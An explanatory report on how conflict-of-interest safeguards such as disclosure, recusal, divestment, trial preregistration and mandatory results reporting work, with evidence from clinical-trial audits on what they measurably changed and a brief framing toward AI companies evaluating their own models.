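# Safeguards against financially conflicted expert judgment: how they work, what they measurably changed, and what could carry over to AI companies

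## Financial conflicts, safeguards and how their effects are measured

A conflict of interest is a financial stake or tie that could pull an expert's judgment away from the interest it should serve, whether or not it does. A mechanic has one when he inspects a car and then earns money from the repairs he recommends. So do a doctor who takes consulting fees from the maker of a drug she prescribes, a stock analyst whose bank wants business from the company he rates, and an AI company that decides whether its own model is safe enough to release. Any of them may judge honestly, but outsiders can rarely tell, so institutions have adopted rules to limit the risk, and researchers have studied whether those rules change what experts conclude.

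The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 chapter by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, gives an influential definition in medicine. It defines a conflict as any set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, career or favours to friends, will unduly influence judgment about a primary interest, such as patients' welfare or sound research. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate. The committee did not claim that money corrupts more than ambition does.

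Organisations that write conflict-of-interest rules often leave the term vague. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* found that, of 54 manuals for writing clinical guidelines that addressed disclosure, only 19 explicitly defined a conflict of interest. The American Academy of Family Physicians worded its definition as though the undue influence had already happened. Two American heart associations preferred the term "Relationships with Industry", the kind of label that the Institute of Medicine committee thought obscured the risk.

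The wording matters because, if a conflict existed only once money had swayed somebody, an institution would have to prove bias before it could act, and the committee argued that it usually cannot. Research and patient care involve many small judgments, motives are hard to infer, and the people competent to check a decision may be able to do so only after the harm is done. Rules therefore address circumstances rather than motives. It is similarly hard to tell whether a rule works, because one expert's decision provides almost no evidence either way. Any effect would show up only across many decisions.

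### What institutions do about a conflict

A safeguard is a rule or arrangement meant to keep a conflict of interest from changing a judgment. A house buyer uses one when she hires her own surveyor instead of the one the seller recommends. The code of ethics of the IFA, a British accountants' body, defines safeguards more strictly, as actions that effectively reduce a threat to an acceptable level. That definition excludes measures that fail, so the looser one suits an inquiry into which safeguards work.

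The Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* (2015) explains that the system for US federal officials is nicknamed "three-D", for disclosure, disqualification and divestiture. Disclosure means telling others about a financial tie, as when a financial adviser mentions that she earns a commission on the fund she is recommending. Senior federal officials file a public form every year listing, among other things, their assets above $1,000, their larger debts and their outside positions.

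Disqualification, or recusal, means stepping out of a particular decision while keeping both the job and the financial interest. In January 2026, less than a week before the argument, Justice Samuel Alito withdrew from a dispute over oil companies' liability for damage to the Louisiana coast because he owned stock in a company that was still part of the litigation in the lower court (Howe, *Supreme Court updates recusals process*, 2026).

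Divestment means selling the asset that creates the conflict. *Prohibited financial interests*, a page of the eCFR, the US government's online compilation of regulations, gives the example of an Air Force employee who owns $33,778 of stock in an aircraft engine manufacturer and is being considered for a job developing a new fighter. He could not do the main work of that job while holding the shares, so the agency may require him to sell them as a condition of getting it. In other cases recusal, or staying out of the conflicted work, is often enough, according to *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, a guide from the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules. Divestment is used when the conflicted work is central to the post or when nobody else can take it over. Where neither remedy is reasonable, an official can grant a waiver, which leaves the conflict in place.

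### Where a safeguard can act

A financial stake can do more harm where the expert has more discretion, and the National Academies chapter lists the points where a trial's lead investigator has it. Suppose a cardiologist runs a trial of a new heart drug and owns shares in the manufacturer. While gathering the evidence, she decides which patients may enter, what counts as a heart attack, and whether to blame the drug when a patient falls ill. In the analysis, she chooses the statistical method and which result to emphasize. She then gives an opinion, perhaps as an adviser to a health authority, that the drug works, and the authority decides whether to approve the drug.

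Bias at an early stage carries through to the later ones. Advisers with no stake in the outcome will still tend to reach a biased verdict if the analysis they read is biased, and no rule about who may sit on the panel can fix that. So it matters at which stage each safeguard acts.

| Safeguard | Where it acts in the cardiologist's case | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the analysis beforehand | Before the evidence comes in, binding the later analysis | Her shares, and her say over which patients enter |
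| Withhold the data | While the evidence accumulates: outsiders see the interim results and she does not | Her shares, and her hand in the final write-up |
| Exclude the person | At the opinion or the decision | Her shares, and any influence she had on the evidence |
| Remove the stake | At every stage after the sale | Old loyalties, and hopes of future work |
| Cut the pay link | Mainly at the opinion: her salary no longer depends on the business it could help | Her employer's own interest in the business |
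| Change who hires the checker | At the review of her evidence or analysis | The checker's other clients |
| Disclose the tie | After the opinion, when others read it | The shares and the opinion itself |

Registering a trial's outcomes before it starts is a familiar way to fix part of the analysis. US regulators cut a pay link in 2003 when they separated stock analysts from investment banking. Unlike everything else in the table, disclosure takes nothing away from the cardiologist, so it can work only through people's reactions. Readers may discount her opinion, she may sell the shares to avoid embarrassment, or somebody may use the information to insist on recusal. The Institute of Medicine committee considered disclosure usually necessary even where it is insufficient. It also said that outside reviewers must be free of conflicts themselves.

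### Compliance and outcome

The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's guide to evaluating policy, distinguishes process evaluations from impact evaluations. A process evaluation examines whether officials delivered a policy as intended and whether it reached the people it was for. An impact evaluation examines whether the policy caused a difference. For a conflict-of-interest rule, a process evaluation would check whether experts complied, for example by filing a disclosure form, leaving the room or selling the stock. An impact evaluation would check whether the rule changed their judgments.

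The figures that institutions publish mostly measure compliance. *Judiciary Posts Justice Alito's 2025 Disclosure* (2026), by Fix the Court, which campaigns for stricter rules on the US Supreme Court, reports that Alito had holdings in 28 companies and recused himself 34 times in 2025, 27 of them because of stock. All but one came when the court was choosing which cases to hear. These figures are good evidence that the rule operates, but they don't measure how he would have voted, so they cannot show that any outcome changed. A judge can also comply fully and still have a substantial stake. *Alito's 'recusal is not required' in climate case, Supreme Court spokesperson says* (Clark and Guillén, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a court spokesperson said Alito need not withdraw from a major climate case. He held shares in oil and gas companies that the ruling would affect, but none in the companies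 that were parties to the case.

Measuring the outcome requires a comparison with something nobody can observe. The effect of a safeguard is the difference between the judgments that experts gave under it and the judgments that the same experts would have given, at the same time, without it. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice* writes this as

effect = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0)

where Y is the outcome and P indicates whether the programme was in force. The second term is the counterfactual. Every research design is a way of estimating it, and the designs differ in how much the reader has to take on trust.

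The simplest method is the before-and-after comparison, which assumes that the outcome would have stayed at its earlier level without the intervention. The World Bank handbook illustrates it with a loan scheme for rice farmers. Yields were 1,000 kilograms a hectare before the loans and 1,100 after, an apparent gain of 100. But if a drought struck in the year of the loans, yields without them would have fallen below 1,000, and the true gain is larger than 100. If the weather improved, the true gain is smaller. The comparison is sound only if nothing else that affects the outcome changed, which is rare.

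Difference-in-differences deals with part of this. The evaluator takes the change in the group subject to the rule and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar group that was not. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a new rule applies to experts with a conflict of interest but not to a comparison group of experts without a conflict.

| Invented example: favourable verdicts | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
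|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted experts | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| Comparison group | 55% | 50% | −5 points |

The comparison group fell from 55% to 50% without any rule, so the evaluator assumes that the conflicted experts would also have fallen 5 points, from 70% to 65%. The estimated effect of the rule is the remaining drop from 65% to 50%, or (50 − 70) − (50 − 55) = −15 points. A before-and-after comparison would give an estimate of −20 points.

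This supposition, that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, is called the parallel-trends assumption. The groups need not start at the same level, and conflicted and unconflicted experts seldom do. Nobody can test the assumption directly, because the conflicted experts' verdicts without the rule never existed, as *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains. Similar movement over several earlier years makes the assumption more plausible but does not prove it. The invented example lacks even this evidence because it has only one reading before the rule and one after, which *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) says is too few to assess whether the trends were parallel. Earlier readings close to a ceiling also help little, because a group that already approves 98% of what it sees has little room to drift upward.

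*What makes a study design quasi-experimental* (2025) points out that groups moving in parallel on one scale will typically not do so on another, so the estimated effect usually depends on the scale. If the conflicted experts would have matched the comparison group's proportional fall rather than its fall in points, they would have gone from 70% to about 63.6%, and the estimated effect shrinks from 15 points to 13.6. The difference is small here but can be large when the two groups start far apart. The checklist in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022) includes a justification of the scale, a plot of the gap between the groups in each period before and after the rule, and a formal calculation of how far the trends could diverge before the conclusion failed.

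A randomised trial requires fewer assumptions. The evaluator randomly assigns some experts or panels to the rule. With large enough numbers, the groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded, so comparing their later verdicts estimates the rule's effect. The measured effect is smaller if some experts assigned to the rule do not follow it. If 100 experts are assigned to a rule, 90 follow it, and following it lowers their share of favourable verdicts by 10 percentage points, the average effect over all 100 is 9 points. Evaluators call the 9 an intention-to-treat estimate and the 10 a treatment-on-the-treated estimate. An institution deciding whether to adopt the rule mostly needs the intention-to-treat estimate. In practice, a rule that takes effect for a whole profession on one day leaves nobody to serve as the control group.

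A fall in favourable verdicts indicates less bias only if too many verdicts were favourable before. If 70% of the drugs in the invented example deserved a favourable verdict, the rule made the experts' judgment worse.

### Three ways to be misled

Difference-in-differences removes changes that affected both groups equally, but not changes that affected only one. Institutions often write conflict rules after a scandal, and a scandal alone may make conflicted experts more careful for a year or two. If the scandal and the rule arrive together, the 15-point estimate includes the effects of both. The estimate can also be too low if the comparison experts sit on the same panels as their conflicted colleagues, because the rule may then have caused some of the comparison group's 5-point fall.

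People also select themselves into or out of the regime. Suppose seven of the ten experts on a panel give favourable verdicts, and four of those seven resign rather than comply with a strict new rule. Three of the remaining six are favourable, so the rate has dropped from 70% to 50% without anyone changing their mind. The institution may have wanted different verdicts from the panel, but the rule has not made any individual expert less biased, and the panel has lost four members. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate committee behind the 1978 financial disclosure law expected it to keep some people out of public office and considered that a point in its favour. An expert can also sell her shares just before the rule starts and so appear in the data as unconflicted, though her opinions are the same. In *Selection and parallel trends*, Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022)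 worked out which kinds of self-selection are compatible with parallel trends and offered ways to gauge how much bias selection could introduce.

The hardest problem to detect is influence that moves to a channel the rule does not cover. A ban on consulting fees leaves a company free to offer research grants, and a recused adviser can still talk to colleagues the evening before the meeting. In an example on the eCFR page, a bank examiner borrows from a bank she examines. The result of her examination cannot change what she owes, so the recusal rule does not apply to the loan, and the agency needs a separate prohibition if it wants to stop the practice. Alito's shares in oil companies outside the climate case are a similar tie. Neither example shows that influence did move, only that it could have. A study that counts the votes of the experts under the rule will miss any such shift, while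 one that tracks the final decision, such as whether the authority approved the drug, is more likely to detect it.

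## Registering a trial's outcomes before it starts

A trial registry is a public database in which investigators describe a clinical trial, ideally before they enrol anyone. The main American one is the National Library of Medicine's ClinicalTrials.gov. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, list what an entry must contain: the trial's purpose and design, who is eligible, where it takes place, whether it is still recruiting, and its primary and secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the one measure that investigators choose in advance to test whether the treatment works. Secondary outcomes are other results they plan to record.

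Suppose the cardiologist with shares in the drug's manufacturer registers heart attacks within three years as her primary outcome. Three years later, heart attacks are equally common with and without the drug, but patients who took it have slightly lower blood pressure. If she writes her paper as though blood pressure had been her primary outcome from the start, readers can discover the switch only because they can look up the outcome she registered.

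An investigator can edit her trial's entry while the trial runs, and sometimes has a good reason to, but ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions with their dates, and anyone can compare them. Other people can therefore detect a changed outcome if they look, but the registry doesn't prevent the change, and some investigators switch outcomes anyway. The date of the first entry matters as much as its content, because an entry filed after she has seen the data doesn't commit her to anything.

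### How picking an outcome produces false positives

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if trials of a useless treatment would show one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A trial that measures one outcome of a useless drug therefore has about a 5% chance of a significant result. If the cardiologist measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that none is significant is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%. For k outcomes, that chance is 1 − 0.95^k. Half of these flukes will make the drug look harmful, so the chance of at least one in its favour is 1 − 0.975^k.

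| Unrelated outcomes measured | Chance of any significant difference | Chance of one that favours the useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |

Real outcomes are correlated, since a patient who has a heart attack is also more likely to die, and this lowers the figures. But an investigator can choose more than the outcome. Five outcomes, two follow-up dates and two ways of handling patients who drop out make twenty possible tests, and readers of the finished paper see only the one she chose. The textbook chapter *False positives, p-hacking and multiple comparisons* uses the term "ghost variable" for a measure that researchers recorded but did not report because it was not significant.

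### The duty to register

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. Investigators were slow to use it, according to Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would require advance registration as a condition of publication. The rule took effect in 2005, and the registration rate rose by 73% within five months that year. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made registration a legal requirement for many trials. These trials must be registered within 21 days after the first participant enrols, according to *Identification Design* (2025), and the entry must declare the outcome measures.

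Journals rely partly on authors to tell them whether a trial was registered on time. Between 2021 and 2023, The BMJ asked authors who submitted trials whether they had registered them in advance. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (2026) reports that, of the 72 who had registered late and answered, 60 wrongly said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question. But most of the trials without timely registration later appeared in other journals, and only about one in six of those articles acknowledged the problem.

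### Large heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin collected the large randomised trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. They included a trial if its direct costs exceeded $500,000 a year and its primary outcome was a cardiovascular risk factor, an event such as a heart attack, or death. They chose large trials because investigators publish nearly all of them, so missing studies could not distort the count much. For each of the 55 trials, they recalculated the relative risk (the rate of the outcome with the treatment divided by the rate without it) and called the result null if the 95% confidence interval included 1.

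| Result on the primary outcome | 30 trials published before 2000 | 25 trials published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| Null | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

A drop that large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0005). All of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

Kaplan and Irvin then considered other explanations. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%), so a shift towards comparing drugs with effective treatments, which are harder to beat, was an unlikely cause. Drug companies were still involved, giving some funding or free medicine to 23 of the 25 later trials, and their influence should push results towards benefit anyway. Better-run trials should make real effects easier to detect, because their estimates are more precise.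 A shortage of promising new drugs was also unlikely, because earlier research had already tested nearly all the treatments.

The study could not rule out every other explanation. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Reporting standards tightened too, and all 25 later papers identified a primary outcome, compared with 23 of the 30 earlier ones.

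The later trials also provide some evidence that doesn't depend on comparing them with earlier ones. In 12 of the 25, the investigators reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, about half of the later trials could have looked positive, close to the earlier 57%. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that every investigator who could have switched would have done so.

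Roughly 16 of the 30 earlier trials in the paper's list, but only 4 of the 25 later ones, had a primary outcome such as artery width, blood pressure or weight, which a drug can often change without preventing illness. This shift in what investigators measured could explain some of the decline in the share of trials showing a benefit. But among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards, so most of the decline remains.

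The other check is less favourable to registration. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was registered before publication, even if patients had already enrolled. Going by the start dates they give, which are the dates of earliest funding, 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov existed, so their investigators can only have registered them partway through. Registering then might still constrain the analysis, but we can learn little from these trials about the effect of committing to outcomes before a trial starts.

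The study is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and registration began for every trial at the same time as other changes around 2000. The paper states that this design does not permit a causal conclusion. The trials also came from a single public funder with its own strict rules on conflicts and data access, so they cannot show what registration does to trials that a manufacturer runs on its own product.

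### Antidepressant trials and the regulator's files

We can't tell from Kaplan and Irvin's count how many of the heart trials should have been positive. Turner and colleagues avoided this problem by using US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files. A company seeking approval for a drug must send the FDA its trial protocols in advance and then the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, so the files include the results for the original primary outcomes.

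In 2008 the group compared these files with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 older antidepressants. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that the companies had published all but one of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. But journals accurately reported only 11% of the negative ones. The rest were unpublished or published with a misleading emphasis on something positive. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. For individual drugs, the advantage was 10% to 41% smaller in the files than in the journals, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

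The 2022 study repeated the exercise for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | Older antidepressants | Newer antidepressants |
|---|---|---|
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% (7 of 15) |
| Advantage over placebo in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Advantage over placebo in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Accurate reporting clearly became more common, but with so few trials the size of the improvement is uncertain. The inflation of 0.05 disappears if the analysis includes only doses that the FDA clearly approved, but those had worked best. Turner and colleagues think it reasonable that the registration rules played a major part in the improvement, but add that lawsuits and embarrassing publications, including their own, might have produced much of it without any rules.

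The table of newer trials lists a registry number for only some of them, so trials with and without one can be roughly compared within the same period. Journals accurately reported six of the eight negative trials with a number, but only one of the seven without, and never published the other six. Five of those six tested a single drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits could explain most of the gap.

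The two registered trials that journals misreported both tested desvenlafaxine, and neither found a significant benefit on its own. The published article pooled them and handled dropouts with a method other than the primary one, and the combined result was significant. Registering an outcome does not prevent this if the investigators leave the method of analysis open.

### Comparisons with a control group

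*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) used a better comparison group, because different funders often compare the same pair of psychiatric drugs. Wyeth, for example, funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial than when the same drugs were compared without that sponsorship. Most of this gap came from selective publication, and Oostrom found little sign that sponsors had designed their trials differently.

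The sponsor's advantage was significantly smaller after the journals' 2005 rule, and it was also smaller in trials registered in advance than in other trials. This comparison is close to a difference-in-differences, and unlike the heart and antidepressant studies, it directly measures the effect of the financial stake. But the rule applied to both sponsored and unsponsored trials, so the comparison shows only whether the gap between them narrowed. Oostrom also notes that norms and reporting practices changed over the same years, and public pressure on drug companies may have affected sponsored trials more.

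Two studies from 2026 compare trials by when investigators registered them. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) counted the diabetes trials with results publicly available from a journal, a registry or a regulator. Among trials from 2008–2016, 77% of those registered in advance had available results (353 of 459), compared with 52% of those registered late (99 of 191). The share for late-registered trials from before 2008 was 47%, only 5 points lower, so a general move towards openness would not explain most of the 25-point gap. The gap could exist because conscientious investigators are more likely both to register on time and to release their results.

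*Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* shows why this kind of selection is a worry. Among trials of exercise after knee replacement, those registered in advance found smaller differences between treatments. They were also better at reporting dropouts and harms and analysing patients in the groups they were first assigned to. Teams this careful might well have reported smaller effects even without a registry.

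### Registration with and without an analysis plan

Oostrom's results suggest that registration helps mainly by making unpublished trials harder to hide. It is less clear whether it also changes how researchers analyse the trials they publish. An unpublished 2015 study by Fang and Humphreys compared medical journals before and after registration requirements and found no change in the distribution of p-values near the usual cut-offs for statistical significance, as cited in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024).

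Brodeur and colleagues examined the same question in economics. The American Economic Association's registry requires only basic information but lets researchers attach a pre-analysis plan, which sets out their hypotheses and how they will test them. The study covered 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading journals from 2018 to 2021, with 15,992 test results. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before the trials ended, 44 with a plan and 39 without.

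Researchers who adjust their analysis until it becomes significant will produce too many results just past the 5% threshold and too few just short of it. Brodeur and colleagues therefore calculated the share of results in a narrow band around the threshold that were significant. This share was about 2 percentage points lower in registered trials than in unregistered ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.45). Among registered trials, it was about 10 points lower in those with an analysis plan than in those without one. Significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones when the trial had a plan, and 2.09 times as likely when it was only registered.

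Bare entries often constrain researchers very little. Some researchers registered outcomes as vague as "health outcomes", and about a third of the estimates in the registered articles were for outcomes missing from the entry. Vagueness is probably not the whole explanation, though, since trials with specific entries did not clearly have fewer suspicious results.

The finding about plans is also fragile. The 10-point difference did not appear at the looser 10% threshold, and trials with a plan did not differ significantly from unregistered trials. Brodeur and colleagues had not included this analysis in their own plan and call it exploratory. Researchers also chose whether to write a plan, and those who did may already have been less inclined to massage their results. Brodeur and colleagues therefore warn that the association might not hold if journals or funders made plans compulsory.

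## Outcomes switched and results withheld despite registration

A registry entry does little to restrain an investigator who files it late, words it vaguely, edits it afterwards or never publishes her results. She can also engage in outcome switching, which means leaving the entry unchanged but reporting a different primary outcome without mentioning the change.

*Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) checked the registry entries for 559 published trials. Investigators had registered 92 of them (16.5%) only after finishing, and another 74 (13.2%) had a missing or unclear primary outcome in the registry. Even an early registration date can mislead, because investigators may add the primary outcome later. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* found that they did so at least 30 days after registration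 in 19 of 346 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. Of 544 registered malaria trials in *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials*, only 382 (70%) had led to a report of any kind.

### How often the published outcome differs

*Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009), an influential early audit, covered 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology from leading journals. Only 147 had a clear primary outcome registered before the trial ended. In 46 of these 147 (31%), the published outcomes differed from the registered ones. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the effect of the difference in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those 23 it favoured a statistically significant result.

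Later audits have found similar rates. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 audits and found that the median share of trials with a mismatched primary outcome was again 31%. The 2019 audit found changes in 33% of the 389 trials with a clear registry entry. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a rate of 27% among 285 gastroenterology trials. The audits cover different fields and define a mismatch differently, so they can't establish a trend, but none suggests that registration has ended outcome switching.

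A mismatch breaches the rules but is only sometimes a sign of bias. In the gastroenterology audit, the most common discrepancy was a different follow-up date (32 of 76 trials), which may reflect a practical problem or a search for the date when the drug looked best. In 13 trials, investigators had promoted a secondary outcome to primary. In the eight audits that examined statistical significance, Jones and colleagues found that switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials. They thought this was probably an underestimate, because auditors rarely see everything the investigators measured.

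A little evidence suggests that journals can reduce outcome switching by requiring registration. In *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture*, primary outcomes were inconsistent in 13 of 38 articles (34%) from journals that required registration and 19 of 33 (58%) from journals that did not. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and careful authors may prefer stricter journals.

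### COMPare: writing to the journals

These audits came too late to warn a paper's first readers. A team at Oxford tried to audit trials as soon as they were published. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial they used a protocol written before it began or, if they couldn't find one, the registry entry from before the start. Two researchers and a senior clinician searched the paper and its appendices for each outcome, which took between one and seven hours per trial. Whenever they found an undisclosed discrepancy, they sent the journal a letter for publication.

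One of the trials, published in the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), tested a 12-week course of sofosbuvir–velpatasvir, a drug combination for hepatitis C. The investigators had named two primary outcomes in advance but correctly reported only one. The other was the share of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects.

| What the investigators specified | What readers found in the paper |
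|---|---|
| Stopping treatment because of side effects, as a primary outcome | The figure, 1 of 624 patients, but as a secondary outcome |
| No detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended | Nothing for that date, only a figure for the fourth week of treatment |
| Virus below the measurable level during treatment, up to week 8 | Figures for weeks 2 and 4 only |
| Change in the amount of virus since the start | The starting average, but no later average to compare it with |
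| Treatment failure, meaning that the virus persisted or returned | The registered outcome, correctly reported |

The journal's editors did not reply to the team, but they gave journalists a list of supposed errors in its assessment. The editors had confused the fourth week after treatment with the fourth week of treatment, and they defended the reporting of treatment failure, which the team had already marked as correct. Demoting the side-effect outcome doesn't seem to have made the drug look better, since only one patient had stopped treatment. But the investigators could have played down a bad result in the same way.

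Across all 67 trials, investigators correctly reported 76% of their 97 primary outcomes and 55% of their 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new. Goldacre and colleagues sent letters about 58 trials (87%), and the journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
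| NEJM | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| The BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |

The Lancet took an average of 150 days to print a letter. The BMJ posted its two letters as online comments and formally corrected one trial. JAMA's editors replied that inaccurate entries were more of an issue for the people who oversee registries. NEJM's editors said that any interested reader could compare the documents, and that they had never required authors to follow CONSORT, the reporting standard that all five journals were listed as endorsing. Editors at JAMA and NEJM blamed a shortage of space for missing outcomes, although papers added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them.

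### When a change is legitimate

The editors of Annals made the best argument against the project. They wrote that, in their experience, outcomes chosen in advance can be poor or wrong, and that advance specification is "not an altar at which to worship". Investigators may find partway through a trial that a measure is unreliable, or that too few patients have enrolled to use deaths as an outcome. Holding them to the original plan would then make the trial worse.

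CONSORT lets investigators change an outcome after a trial starts if they disclose and explain the change in the paper. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted every openly declared switch as correct reporting, without judging the reasons. They also added two outcomes to their own study and disclosed the additions. Their count of 58 trials excludes disclosed changes but includes trials whose only fault was a missing or added secondary outcome. Far fewer trials, 13 of 67 (19%), left out a primary outcome altogether.

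Authors rarely disclosed that outcomes had changed. In the COMPare trials, they labelled only 14% of the new outcomes as new. In the malaria audit, the primary outcome differed completely from the registered one in 124 of 466 journal articles and partly in another 98, but authors gave a specific reason in only four.

### The duty to post results

An audit of published papers can't detect unpublished trials. The drug company SmithKline Beecham concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts, and the consequences came to light in the early 2000s, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an article from the magazine Undark reprinted by The Good Men Project.

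The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires a trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for it, to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. This applies to most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, except the earliest-stage ones. Sponsors must submit tables of the primary and secondary outcomes and of harms, so they have less room to choose what to show than in a journal article. Detailed rules did not take effect until 2017. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial, and the government can withhold research grants, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026).

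DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due under the detailed rules by September 2019. They left out the 666 overdue trials whose sponsors had official permission to delay.

| Trials due by September 2019 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor posted results on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
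| Sponsor posted results late | 964 | 22.9% |
| No results | 1,523 | 36.2% |

Compliance had not improved since July 2018. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, with about three times the odds of reporting on time after adjustment for other differences between trials. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31% reported on time. These differences don't fit the idea that sponsors withhold results mainly to protect profits. Academics have little to gain from writing up a failed trial, and large companies have staff to handle the paperwork. But when companies missed the deadline, they were more likely than universities to leave the results unreported. DeVito and colleagues could not tell whether the companies were hiding unfavorable results.

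Results missing from the registry may still be available elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017 and found results in the registry for 46% and in journal articles for 69%.

For years the FDA hardly used its powers. On 30 March 2026 it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. The FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results. An independent tracker put the figure at 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*. The tracker's figure is well below the 36% of 2019, though some of that fall may come from sponsors reporting old trials late, since late results still count. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, says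 the law is hard to enforce because officials must dig into each trial's files to see whether it applies.

When the FDA sent those messages, it had issued eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2017 and had imposed no fines, though by one estimate it could have collected more than $120 billion. In October 2026 it sent notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). A sponsor that doesn't act within 30 days of a notice risks further enforcement.

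### Whether checking raises reporting

In 2012 the European Commission issued a guideline telling sponsors to post results on the EU register within 12 months, but there was no formal means of enforcing it. Six years later an Oxford team found results for only 49.5% of the 7,274 trials due, according to Endpoints News' *Pharma companies outperform institutions in European clinical trial reporting*. The team's paper, *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, reported so many inconsistent entries that even regulators might have been unable to tell which sponsors had complied.

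After a House of Commons committee pressed them over missing results in 2018 and 2019, British universities and hospitals moved ahead of their European peers. By May 2021 the main non-commercial sponsors in Britain had posted results for 94% of their due trials on the EU register, compared with 55% for leading non-commercial sponsors across Europe. British universities did far worse on the American registry, which the committee had not focused on. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about nine in ten of their due trials on that registry had no results. Only four of those overdue trials clearly fell under US law, although a court ruling that year probably added others.

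The contrast suggests that attention matters even without fines, though it probably exaggerates the effect, because the two registries hold different trials and a university may see little point in posting the same results twice. Evidence from national regulators is similar but weaker. *Euro Roundup*, a news column from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that regulators in six European countries had begun prompting sponsors, while four others appeared to be doing little or nothing. TranspariMED called the prompting "remarkably successful", but it is not a neutral judge because it had campaigned for such reminders.

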